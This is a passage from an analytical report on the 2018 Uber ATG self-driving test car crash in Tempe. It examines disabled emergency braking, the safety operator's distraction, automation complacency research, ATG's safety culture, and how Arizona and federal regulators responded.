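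Volvo simulated how the system would have responded. Its engineers used video of the crash to create 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. In the simulation, the system detected that she was on a collision path at 50 metres. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

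Volvo's AEB would have started braking only about 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency. The outcomes differ mainly because Volvo's system would have braked hard straight away. Both systems allowed time for the driver to react or the danger to pass, but Volvo's would have given a warning, waited 1.1 seconds and then braked. Uber's waited a second without a warning, then gave one and did not brake hard.

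Several assumptions favour Volvo's result. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but Herzberg was wearing a dark coat at night and her bicycle had no side reflectors. It also assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In the 17 successful variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear of it. Video from the car shows her looking over her shoulder towards it about a second before the collision, and a person who hesitates at that moment does not get clear. The NTSB also gives the system's upper operating speed for pedestrians as 43 mph and its greatest speed reduction for them as 28 mph. The test car was going slightly faster than 43 mph when the braking would have started, so a 28 mph reduction would have left it at about 15 mph, whereas the simulation gave a speed under 10 mph. The NTSB does not explain the difference.

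Physical tests deal with some of these doubts. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model and year of Volvo, at the same speed, and a motorised dummy that crossed the road pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. According to IIHS, this showed that the system could brake for such a pedestrian in the dark. Two other sets of tests also had good results, but not at the speed of the crash. IIHS researchers found an XC90 "extremely capable" of avoiding pedestrians in track tests at 35 mph. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, and it avoided an adult pedestrian at up to 37 mph.

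AEB systems of that age were often unreliable. The American motoring organisation AAA (2024) compared cars from 2017 and 2018 with cars from 2024 at speeds up to 35 mph. The older cars avoided 51 per cent of collisions, while the newer cars avoided all of them. The older cars' rate fell with speed, from 73 per cent at 12 mph to 33 per cent at 35 mph. Volvo's system may well have been better than these group figures suggest, but they are still a reason for caution about a simulation with perfect sensors at 43 mph.

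David Zuby, the IIHS's chief research officer, said that Volvo's system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash". The NTSB wrote that it "might have", which fits the evidence on prevention better. Together, the simulation and the Thatcham test make it likely that the car would at least have hit Herzberg much more slowly.

### Is false braking a good enough reason?

ATG's engineers had a real problem because experimental software makes errors, and a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. Even a production car, a Tesla Model 3, slowed unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles of driving by IIHS researchers, and seven of those times coincided with tree shadows on the road. The braking was too gentle to be dangerous, but Jessica Jermakian, a senior research engineer at the IIHS, warned that unnecessary braking could pose crash risks in heavy traffic, especially if it were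 more forceful.

ATG's own crash records weakly support this. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while the ADS was driving, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report whether anyone was hurt or how many of these 25 followed a sudden stop, and a car waiting at a red light can also be hit from behind.

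Whether suppression reduced the overall danger depends on how many false emergencies the ADS detected for each real one, and how much harm a needless hard stop does compared with a collision that nobody brakes for. If, for illustration, there were a thousand false emergencies for each real one, braking for all of them would mean a thousand needless hard stops in traffic to prevent one serious crash, and a careful engineer could reasonably refuse. Refusing would be hard to defend if there were only five. The NTSB publishes no such ratio for the software in the crash, so nobody outside ATG can check the trade-off.

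The NTSB accepted part of the engineers' argument. It wrote that briefly suppressing a planned movement may be reasonable from a technical perspective, since a developmental system will make errors. But it objected to combining suppression with not braking when braking could only soften a crash, because together they reduced the car's *safety redundancy*, the extra defences that still work when one fails. Switching off Volvo's system removed another defence. The NTSB concluded that the braking design and the deactivation both increased the risk of testing on public roads, and that the danger from the system's limitations depended on what other protection was in place, which in an emergency like this one was the operator.

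This is the stronger position, because the fear of false braking justifies only part of ATG's design. It could justify a delay before hard braking, but it does not explain why the ADS gave no alert when the delay began. A false alert does not surprise the driver behind, although too many might teach an operator to ignore the sound. Nor does the fear explain the absence of Volvo's AEB, which ordinary customers drove with every day and which the companies had removed for other reasons. If ATG could not trust its own software to brake, it had even more need of a second system that it could trust to do so.

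The incompatibility between the two systems was a better excuse, at least for a time. Running both without changes might have interfered with the ADS's radar or sent conflicting commands to the brakes, and either could have caused a crash. But that risk was a reason to solve the problem before driving at 45 mph on public roads, and ATG solved it within nine months of Herzberg's death.

### What ATG changed

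When ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it kept Volvo's collision warning and AEB active while the ADS was driving. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority, depending on the circumstances, when both command emergency braking.

ATG also shortened action suppression to less than a second while testing the effect, then removed it. The new software braked in an emergency even if braking could only make the impact less severe, and ATG raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The NTSB does not mention any change to the 7 m/s² cap.

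ATG told investigators that false alarms had not increased as a result. This suggests that the original fear was exaggerated, or that ATG's changes to its perception and prediction software had made it out of date. However, the only evidence is ATG's own report, based on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh where its cars drove at no more than 25 mph.

Part of the safety improvement comes from the lower speed rather than the new braking rules. At 25 mph, the car travels about 13 metres in 1.2 seconds of warning, and by the same rough method as before, it can stop in about 11 metres under the new limits. At the speed of the Tempe crash, the car would still hit the pedestrian at about 23 mph under the same limits.

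## Why was the operator not watching the road?

ATG's braking design relied on the operator to watch the road, and she was not watching it. She had put her phone in the centre console before the drive began, so her inattention was more than a momentary lapse. But ATG had also given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people do badly, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing her.

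### What the recordings show

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. NTSB investigators analysed the video of the operator and found that she spent 34 per cent of the moving time looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car hit Herzberg about 23.5 minutes later.

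In about the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final one began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the car's radar first detected Herzberg, and ended about 1 second before impact.

The video also shows the operator taking a phone from a backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and placing it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. Streaming records show that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip on public roads.

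She gave investigators a different account. She said her personal phone was in her purse and her company phone on the passenger seat, and that she was using the ADS's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's log shows that she had not touched it for 19 minutes and that it had displayed nothing that needed a response. In *Death By Uber 1*, Marc Green, who writes on human factors (the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they use machines), reports another version, in which she said she was only listening to the show and was looking at a different phone to monitor Slack, the messaging app ATG used to communicate with operators. The camera did not cover the bottom of the console, so the video alone cannot show which screen she was looking at. If she was reading work messages, she was doing part of her job as Green describes it, but she was still not watching the road.

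### How long would an attentive operator have had?

The NTSB worked out what a driver watching the road could have done. The ADS first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was finishing a long curve and about to emerge from under a highway overpass. Drivers in a curve do not typically look outside their own lane, so even an attentive driver might have missed her then. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet away, just as Herzberg entered the lane next to the car's. A driver would normally have been looking there. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the ADS's first detection, would have stopped the car before it reached her. The Board rounded this to 2 to 4 seconds to see her and respond.

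Darkness was less of an obstacle than the dashcam video suggests. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague in dark clothing who was holding a bicycle near the median, and could see the colleague from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew somebody would be there, so the test shows what was visible rather than what a driver at 45 mph would have noticed.

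The 1.9-second figure is probably too short, because it seems to leave out the extra time a braking car takes to reach the same spot. From just under 45 mph, a car braking fully stops in about 22 metres. The car had 74 metres, so a driver could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking and still stopped, if the brakes took full effect at once.

However, the operator was supervising a machine, and supervisors tend to react more slowly than drivers. Green, in *Death By Uber 3*, describes a 2009 simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson in which another vehicle came in from the left. Drivers responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4. With a 2.4-second reaction time, an operator in Tempe would have been too late by the NTSB's figure and only just in time by the distance calculation.

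An attentive operator would also have had to judge whether the car was going to brake by itself. ATG expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, and the NTSB does not describe any display of how the ADS classified objects. The main sign of trouble would have been the car's failure to slow for Herzberg. To stop in time, the ADS had to start braking by about 2.2 seconds before impact, given its braking limits, and the operator had to brake fully by about 1.2 seconds before impact. An operator who trusted the software until it could no longer stop in time would therefore have had only about a second to react. One used to the car's normally gradual braking would have become suspicious earlier.

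Green concludes that many normal drivers would have hit Herzberg and that supervisors were even less likely to avoid her, but accepts that the odds would have been better had the operator been watching the road. The NTSB concludes only that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash "or mitigate the impact". The second possibility is hard to dispute, because even late braking would have reduced the speed.

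### Why people monitor automation badly

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely, typically because it seldom fails. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this affects performance. In four 30-minute sessions of a computer flight simulation, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some volunteers and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers in the constant-reliability groups were much worse at detecting the automation's failures than those in the variable-reliability groups. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures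 very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

In a later review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) similarly found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They also found that it affects experts as well as beginners.

These findings fit Tempe only partly. ATG gave the operator few manual tasks while the ADS was driving, and her main distraction was one she had brought with her. Monitoring alone can also fail, because the longer people watch for a rare event, the less likely they are to notice it. Psychologists call this a *vigilance decrement*. Green cites a common estimate that it sets in after 25 to 30 minutes, and a simulator study by Missy Cummings in which the average driver on a dull road began "checking out" after 20 minutes. The Tempe crash happened after almost 39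 minutes on public roads.

Green also describes an experiment closer to the crash, in which Fu and colleagues (2020) had people supervise a simulated automated car as pedestrians walked beside the road and sometimes crossed. As long as the car occasionally missed a crossing pedestrian, its supervisors stayed alert and braked in time. But when it missed one after a run in which it had detected every pedestrian, most of the supervised cars hit that pedestrian.

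Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, studied people who repeatedly supervised a car on the same route. They had 45 people take five 25-minute drives through a simulated city, one or two days apart. The car steered, braked and accelerated. Participants had to monitor it, and had a phone holder and a tablet with a video app within reach. A gaze-tracking system warned them if they looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at once, or for 10 seconds in any 30.

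For 22 of the participants, the car drove without their help until the last drive. The other 23 had to take over five times on each drive, after a warning. Near the end of the final drive, the car failed to respond to a speed limit sign and a construction barrier, and gave no warning. At the residential speed limit, participants had 5.8 seconds from the sign to the barrier.

| Response to the silent failure | Car had handled everything | Car had regularly asked for takeovers |
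|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Participants who had regularly taken over also reacted faster. There were too few collisions to compare, and most participants were young men in a simulator who knew they were in a study. Even so, five drives were enough for some people to respond dangerously late to a barrier that was easy to see, and the operator in Tempe had completed her route many more times than that.

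Practice at taking over may not have a lasting effect on trust. In another simulator study, *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), drivers' trust in the automation dropped immediately after it failed but then fully recovered.

### Was the phone a "typical effect" of complacency?

The NTSB attributed the operator's failure to detect Herzberg to "prolonged visual distraction, a typical effect of automation complacency", but it also called her 26.5-second look away from the road a clear example of deliberate distraction. A lapse of vigilance, in which a person means to watch the road but their attention drifts, differs from a violation, in which they decide to do something the rules forbid. ATG forbade operators to use phones while driving.

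The timing suggests a violation. The operator put the phone in the console before leaving the garage, and the show began streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road. She made these preparations before the trip, so a loss of vigilance during it cannot explain them.

Complacency could still explain why she thought it was safe to look away. In a statement attached to the report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg argued that she looked at a phone so often because she had made the same trip successfully 73 times. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, similarly argues that the important question is what made her comfortable looking away for so long, whatever she was looking at. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it, because the NTSB gives gaze figures only for the night of the crash. If video from earlier shifts had shown her looking away more as the months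 passed, it would have supported the Board's explanation. If she had streamed shows from her first shifts working alone, experience with the ADS would explain much less.

It is also unclear whether the operator was unusually inattentive. She spent 34 per cent of the time looking at the bottom of the console alone, while participants in Nkusi and colleagues' study looked away from the road about 20 per cent of the time, including looks at the instrument panel. But the participants had a system that warned them when they looked away, and she did not.

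Green has a more basic objection to the word "complacency". One definition the NTSB cites, from a NASA report, is "self-satisfaction" based on an unjustified assumption that the system is working. Green argues that this explains nothing, because nobody can observe self-satisfaction, and that it places the fault in the operator's head instead of her circumstances. The criticism is fair for that definition but not for the experiments, which measured how many failures people detected and how that number changed with the automation's reliability.

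Whether the operator's inattention was a lapse or a violation matters a great deal for blame, and prosecutors later charged her, but it matters less for prevention. If it was a lapse that most people would eventually have, replacing her would have done little good. If it was a violation, a more conscientious operator might have saved Herzberg, but ATG also had a better chance of discovering it, because a supervisor can see on video that an operator keeps looking down. An operator whose mind has wandered may still be facing the road.

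### The job ATG designed

ATG required its operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. They also had to tag unusual events on the tablet, which took one or two touches. In STAMP terms, the operator was a controller who seldom needed to act and whose process model of the ADS came largely from trips that it had handled successfully.

The operator did respond when the system alerted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the emergency, however, its alert came too late to help.

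Until autumn 2017, ATG put two people in each car. One monitored the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded events on a laptop from the passenger seat. ATG combined the two jobs in September and October after it introduced the tablet, which made tagging simpler. It told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. The operator in the crash had begun her training as the second person and started working alone on 25 October, less than five months before Herzberg's death.

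The change gave the person watching the road a second task, the condition in which monitoring suffered in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment. That task didn't directly distract the operator in the crash, since she had not used the tablet for 19 minutes. The absence of a colleague probably mattered more, because a second person might have seen Herzberg and would almost certainly have noticed a television show. Green, drawing on an article in Wired, writes that only a few days before the crash, at least one ATG supervisor had urged the company to bring back the second person because cars with lone operators often returned damaged.

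In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley use the term "automation abuse" for automating a task without properly considering how people will perform afterwards. This tends to leave the operator with whatever the machine does not do. ATG's arrangement fits this description well, because the ADS did all the routine driving and the operator had to stay ready for the rare moment when it failed.

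ATG could have used its cameras to find out how operators were coping. It said that managers checked videos at random, but it could not document how often. It acknowledged that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG found through these checks that 18 operators had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its disciplinary policy made using a phone while operating a car grounds for dismissal.

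Because ATG checked so few videos, the 18 cases give only a minimum for how many operators used their phones. They do show that the company knew about the problem before the crash, including while it was moving to lone operators. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at ATG had ever reviewed video of the operator involved in the crash. Her colleagues had never reported her, and ATG had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The control structure included video feedback about operators, but the company mostly reviewed it when it already suspected a problem.

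### What ATG changed, and how well such measures work

When ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. The person in the driver's seat no longer had to tag events. When that person looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. ATG also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Before the crash, it had allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a required break after 4.5.

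The shorter driving periods would not have affected this crash, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes. Shorter periods may reduce fatigue, but the studies Green cites suggest that attention can start to fail long before a two-hour break.

Gaze alerts would have had a better chance of working, though probably not in the final seconds. Her last look down lasted about 5 seconds, so a 5-second alert would have sounded about when she looked up anyway. A limit on total time spent looking down would have triggered an alert much earlier. On average, she looked down for about 10 of every 30 seconds of driving, roughly the warning threshold in Nkusi and colleagues' study. Alerts would probably have interrupted her repeatedly during the trip, and a supervisor who received the reports promptly could have told her to stop.

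A person who looks up may still not be paying attention. Some participants in Nkusi and colleagues' study reacted dangerously late or crashed despite having gaze alerts, though the study cannot show how much the alerts helped because every participant had them. After one long look away, a participant could cancel the warning by looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds. Railways have had similar trouble with pedals and buttons that train drivers must press regularly to prove they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), drivers can learn to respond automatically even when they are no longer fully aware of what is happening around them.

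Bringing back the second person is the most direct remedy for an operator who watches television, since few people would do that beside a colleague who is also monitoring the road. The NTSB says this change and the live monitoring begin to address the weaknesses in ATG's oversight, but it cites no measurements of how much better two people are than one at detecting a failure. The second person also tags events on the tablet, so they sometimes have to look away from the road.

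## What did the company and the regulators fail to control?

ATG had a camera on every operator but seldom reviewed the video. The NTSB attributed this to an "inadequate safety culture", which it also blamed for ATG's poor risk assessment and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. The Board also found that Arizona had let ATG test on its roads without asking how it would protect the public, and that no federal rule required anyone to ask.

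### Who was responsible for safety at ATG?

Uber set up ATG in 2015, and by March 2018 the division had more than 1,000 employees in five locations. The Tempe centre had 40 test cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors. The NTSB found that ATG had no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations assessed it as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. ATG had a list of core values but no formal safety plan that set out who had to assess which risks.

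At ATG, the manager responsible for keeping the cars on the road also had to decide when to withdraw them. Nobody else had the specific task of objecting, although a conscientious manager might do both jobs well.

ATG had a sound written policy on drug testing, modelled on the federal rules for commercial drivers. It called for tests before hiring, at random, on suspicion and after a crash. But ATG never tested the operator in the Tempe crash, before or after it happened. Her supervisor reached the scene almost at once and did not ask her to take a test. ATG's only policy on fatigue was a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without penalty. The ban on phones appeared in a general policy booklet, and operators did not sign the ban separately.

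The NTSB measured ATG against a *safety management system* (SMS), a four-part, organisation-wide arrangement for managing risk that is standard in aviation.

| Part of an SMS | Purpose | What ATG lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods, processes and responsibilities | A company safety plan, and consistent use of the policies it had |
| Safety risk management | Decides where the organisation needs new or better risk controls | Enough backup for an experimental system that was bound to make errors |
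| Safety assurance | Checks that existing controls work and looks for new risks | Regular review of the operator videos |
| Safety promotion | Trains staff and communicates about safety | Individual sign-off on policies, and supervisors who applied them consistently |

In STAMP terms, risk management chooses the constraints and assurance provides feedback about whether they hold. The weakness in risk management is clearest in the order of ATG's decisions. ATG moved to lone operators in September and October 2017. A 2018 Business Insider investigation, drawing on internal documents and seven current and former employees, describes a November 2017 email in which ATG engineers announced that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. This appears to be the origin of action suppression. If so, ATG made the operator solely responsible for emergencies within about two months of taking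 away the operator's colleague.

ATG's decisions to prevent the car from braking hard and to use one operator instead of two might each have been defensible alone, since hard braking and a second operator both make a car safer to supervise. But ATG had given nobody the job of considering the two decisions together. One engineer told Business Insider that teams often did not know when another team had disabled a feature. This is one person's account, but it fits the NTSB's description of the organisation.

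### Warnings and pressure

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, and six other executives and lawyers. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* made the email public that December.

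The BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* quotes Miller as writing that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that ATG should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". One car had driven along a pavement for several metres. Another had avoided a collision only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved. Miller also complained that several operators had not been properly vetted or trained, and that senior managers left incident logs unreviewed for days or weeks. He recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85 per cent, halting tests after every accident and reviewing even minor incidents immediately.

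Miller almost certainly sent this warning. The Information published the text, and *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that the publication verified the claims with current and former employees. His figures are harder to check. The NTSB's count of ATG's earlier crashes and incidents averages roughly two a month, while Miller's figure implies up to 14 in February alone. However, the NTSB counted only those that happened while the ADS was driving, and Miller seems to have counted any damage to a car, including damage caused by operators.

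His two figures, 14 incidents in February and one incident every 15,000 miles, also imply that the fleet drove 210,000 miles that month, or about 52,000 a week. International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* reported that the fleet was driving just over 20,000 miles a week, apparently about a year earlier. ATG had since expanded its testing, so 52,000 is possible, but no published record confirms it.

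By the time the email became public, Miller was working at a rival self-driving truck company led by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired in 2017. This might have influenced what Miller said later, but he wrote the email while he worked for Uber and before the fatal crash.

The warning probably came too late to save Herzberg. An 85 per cent cut would have taken most of the cars off the road, but executives would have had to agree to it and carry it out within five days. Miller's complaint about the logs matters more. If he was right, ATG was collecting evidence of its own failures and leaving much of it unread, just as it had left the video unwatched.

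According to Business Insider, Meyhofer received a second warning a couple of days before the crash, when one of the lead operators sent him a long list of grievances about how ATG ran the operator programme. Operators complained of long hours, poor communication and, above all, working alone.

Reports of pressure from above should be treated with more caution. Business Insider's sources said that ATG's leaders feared Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride around April 2018. The reporters saw a product document from November 2017 that set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a large demonstration at the end of the year. The engineers sent their email about emergency manoeuvres two days after that document.

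The timing suggests a link to the demonstration, but the email gave safety as the reason. The engineers argued that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. One employee told the reporters that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The documents therefore support the timing and the stated reason, but the link to the demonstration is an inference. The stated reason also resembles what ATG later told the NTSB about false alarms.

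The claim that Uber pushed for test miles has better support, partly because Uber conceded some of it. In its safety report, quoted by Business Insider, Uber wrote that some of ATG's measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". ATG had judged its software by how far the cars drove without human help, which can discourage operators from taking over when they should. In March 2018 the company was struggling to reach its Arizona target of 13 miles per intervention, according to a New York Times report relayed in Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) notes that Uber also hoped to launch a self-driving car service in Arizona by that December.

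Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* says that switching from two operators per car to one doubled the miles ATG could log with the same number of operators. Former employees also said that bonuses rewarded teams for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had since ended them.

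If this pressure contributed to the crash, it most likely did so through ATG's decision to have the operator work alone. ATG had a commercial reason to make that change and no safety manager to question it. There is no evidence that the pressure led her to stream a television show.

### Is "safety culture" only a label?

An investigator who knows that somebody has died can find lapses in almost any organisation, describe them as an inadequate safety culture and then name that culture as their cause. The NTSB comes close to this when it calls ATG's failures "a consequence of" its safety culture, because those same failures are the main evidence that the culture was inadequate. The NTSB also did not compare ATG's safety organisation with those of other developers, so its investigation cannot show how unusual ATG was.

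The objection is much weaker against the specific gaps, because for each one it is possible to ask what would have happened without it.

ATG's failure to review video of its operators is the lapse most clearly linked to the crash. The NTSB's evidence doesn't establish whether the operator looked down as often on earlier shifts, but if so, a supervisor who checked a few recordings would probably have noticed. ATG had reason to check because it had already caught other operators using phones.

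The lack of risk assessment can also be linked to the crash, through the braking design and the use of a lone operator. A competent assessor would have asked what would stop the car if the software recognised a hazard late while the operator was looking away, and the answer was nothing, because Volvo's automatic emergency braking was switched off. It is less certain that a safety manager could have made ATG act on that answer, since a company under pressure can overrule its safety manager.

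Other gaps had little or no effect on the crash. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the operator knew of the phone ban, so signing a separate policy would have taught her nothing new. Investigators found no sign that drugs or fatigue had affected her, so better drug testing or a fuller fatigue policy would not have changed the outcome. The Board presents the drug testing only as a sign of poor management. ATG's failure to test her did affect the investigation, because without toxicology results the NTSB had to rely on a police drug-recognition expert who examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test.

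Hindsight cannot explain all of the evidence, because the phone violations, Miller's email and the operator's list of grievances all date from before the crash. People inside ATG had already noticed that the controls were weak.

### What ATG reformed before its sale

After the crash, ATG reviewed its own organisation and commissioned an outside review. It set up a separate safety department under a new head with long experience of safety management, and hired an aviation specialist to run operational safety. The operational safety and training teams moved out of the operations department and became independent of the people who developed and tested the software. This addressed an earlier conflict, in which the head of operations also judged whether operations were safe.

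ATG also introduced "concern reporting", which let any employee raise a safety problem and request a halt to testing. Before this, Miller had to write to executives and hope they acted. Each operator now signed the phone and disciplinary policies. ATG adopted a fatigue policy and gave investigators records of regular drug tests.

The NTSB thought that these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit of all ATG's reforms. But in late 2018, Business Insider's sources said that Meyhofer and most of his closest lieutenants were still in charge, and that the safety team had mostly been compiling a list of safety terms. Uber answered that the team was also working on safety tests. When employees raised the allegations at a company meeting, Khosrowshahi admitted several times that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

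ATG told investigators in May 2019 that a full SMS would take four to five years, and expected to finish by 2024. When the NTSB published its report, ATG was still testing only on its short, low-speed loop in Pittsburgh. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. ATG therefore never fully tested the reforms under the conditions that had strained the old organisation, with a large fleet and a launch date.

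### What Arizona asked of ATG

Arizona became Uber's main testing ground after the company left California. Uber's cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016, and Morris writes that regulators quickly stopped the tests. International Business Times reports that they did so because Uber lacked a valid permit. In a company document quoted in the Dailymotion item, Uber credited the Phoenix area's "favorable regulatory environment" and its weather.

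Governor Doug Ducey set Arizona's rules by executive order. His August 2015 order allowed companies to test automated vehicles, with or without a person inside, and did not require them to apply. Its only condition specific to automated driving was that somebody, in the car or elsewhere, direct the vehicle if necessary.

Ducey issued a new order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required companies testing empty cars to state in writing that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a reasonably safe state if the system failed, and met registration and insurance rules. The state transportation department had no process for checking these statements. Companies that kept a person in the car did not have to submit a statement, so ATG never did.

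Arizona's rules rested on much the same assumption as ATG's braking design, that a person in the driver's seat would deal with whatever the software got wrong. The state could suspend testing, which was a strong control action. Ducey used it on 26 March, two days after Morris reported that officials had no plans to change their hands-off approach. But Arizona had not required any information about how ATG supervised its operators, so it had little basis for acting before the fatal crash.

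Stricter rules would not necessarily have prevented the crash. California's permit for testing with an operator in the car required operator training, earlier testing under controlled conditions, active monitoring by the operator, and reports of crashes and every system disengagement. ATG already tested on a closed course, gave operators at least three weeks of training and told them to watch the road. It could probably have met most of these conditions on paper with the same car and a lone operator.

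Pennsylvania's guidance addresses the weakness in Tempe more directly. Companies are asked to explain how they will deal with inattentive operators and, for tests above 25 mph, to use either a second person in the front seat or a lone operator with enhanced training. However, Pennsylvania published the guidance in July 2018, partly in response to the crash. Participation is voluntary, although by the time of the NTSB's report all six companies testing in the state had applied, and the state had asked each for more information. Even if the guidance had existed in 2017, ATG could have chosen the training option and kept its lone operators. The NTSB acknowledges that no comprehensive study has examined which state rules improve safety.

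The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight" as a contributing factor. The failure was the governor's more than the department's, since his orders had not told the department to require applications for testing. The NTSB (2019) directed its recommendations more appropriately when it addressed its letter about Arizona's rules to Governor Ducey.

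### What the federal regulator asked

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers and the use of vehicles on their roads. An experimental ADS with a human supervisor doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the software drives and the person catches its errors. Uber broke no federal standard by switching off Volvo's AEB, because none required cars to have it.

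In 2017 NHTSA published guidance that listed 12 areas of safety and invited developers to describe their approach to each in a self-assessment. Developers did not have to submit one, and NHTSA did not evaluate those it received. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted assessments, while 62 had permits to test in California. ATG published its first in November 2018, almost eight months after the crash. Monitoring the driver's engagement was the issue most relevant to Tempe, but the guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether it was "reasonable and appropriate".

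The NTSB's statement of probable cause names Arizona's transportation department but not NHTSA. In his own statement, Landsberg more bluntly urged NHTSA to put "safety first and technology advancement second".

### What happened to the recommendations?

The status of the NTSB's six recommendations, shown below, comes from two of its web pages, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (updated in April 2026) and *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

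| Number | Addressed to | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an ADS on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate these reports, including how companies monitor operators | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting response |
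| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures | Closed 15 December 2020 |
| H-19-52 | ATG | Complete its SMS | Closed 26 April 2024 |

The two closed recommendations show less progress than the table may suggest. The association could only inform and encourage the states, and the NTSB says that many still have no requirements focused on managing risk. The Board closed the recommendation to ATG more than three years after Uber agreed to sell the division, so the closure date alone does not show that anyone finished the SMS.

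The SMS recommendation also applied to ATG alone, and only regulators could require other developers to change. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, urged those developers to build an SMS too, telling them, "You do not have to have the crash first," as TTNews reported. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his written testimony for a Senate hearing the next day, Sumwalt (2019) said the Board remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies doing similar tests.

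NHTSA declined to do so. In a letter of 6 March 2020, NHTSA (2020) wrote that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information in self-assessments. It called voluntary disclosure the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, promised to reconsider once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable.

NHTSA's argument is reasonable for the software itself. The NTSB agrees that it is difficult to devise a standard test of how well an ADS detects, classifies and predicts. But the argument is much weaker for the safeguards around road testing. Even without an agreed measure of perception, a regulator can ask how many people are in the car, whether its automatic braking is on and how often a supervisor checks the operator video.

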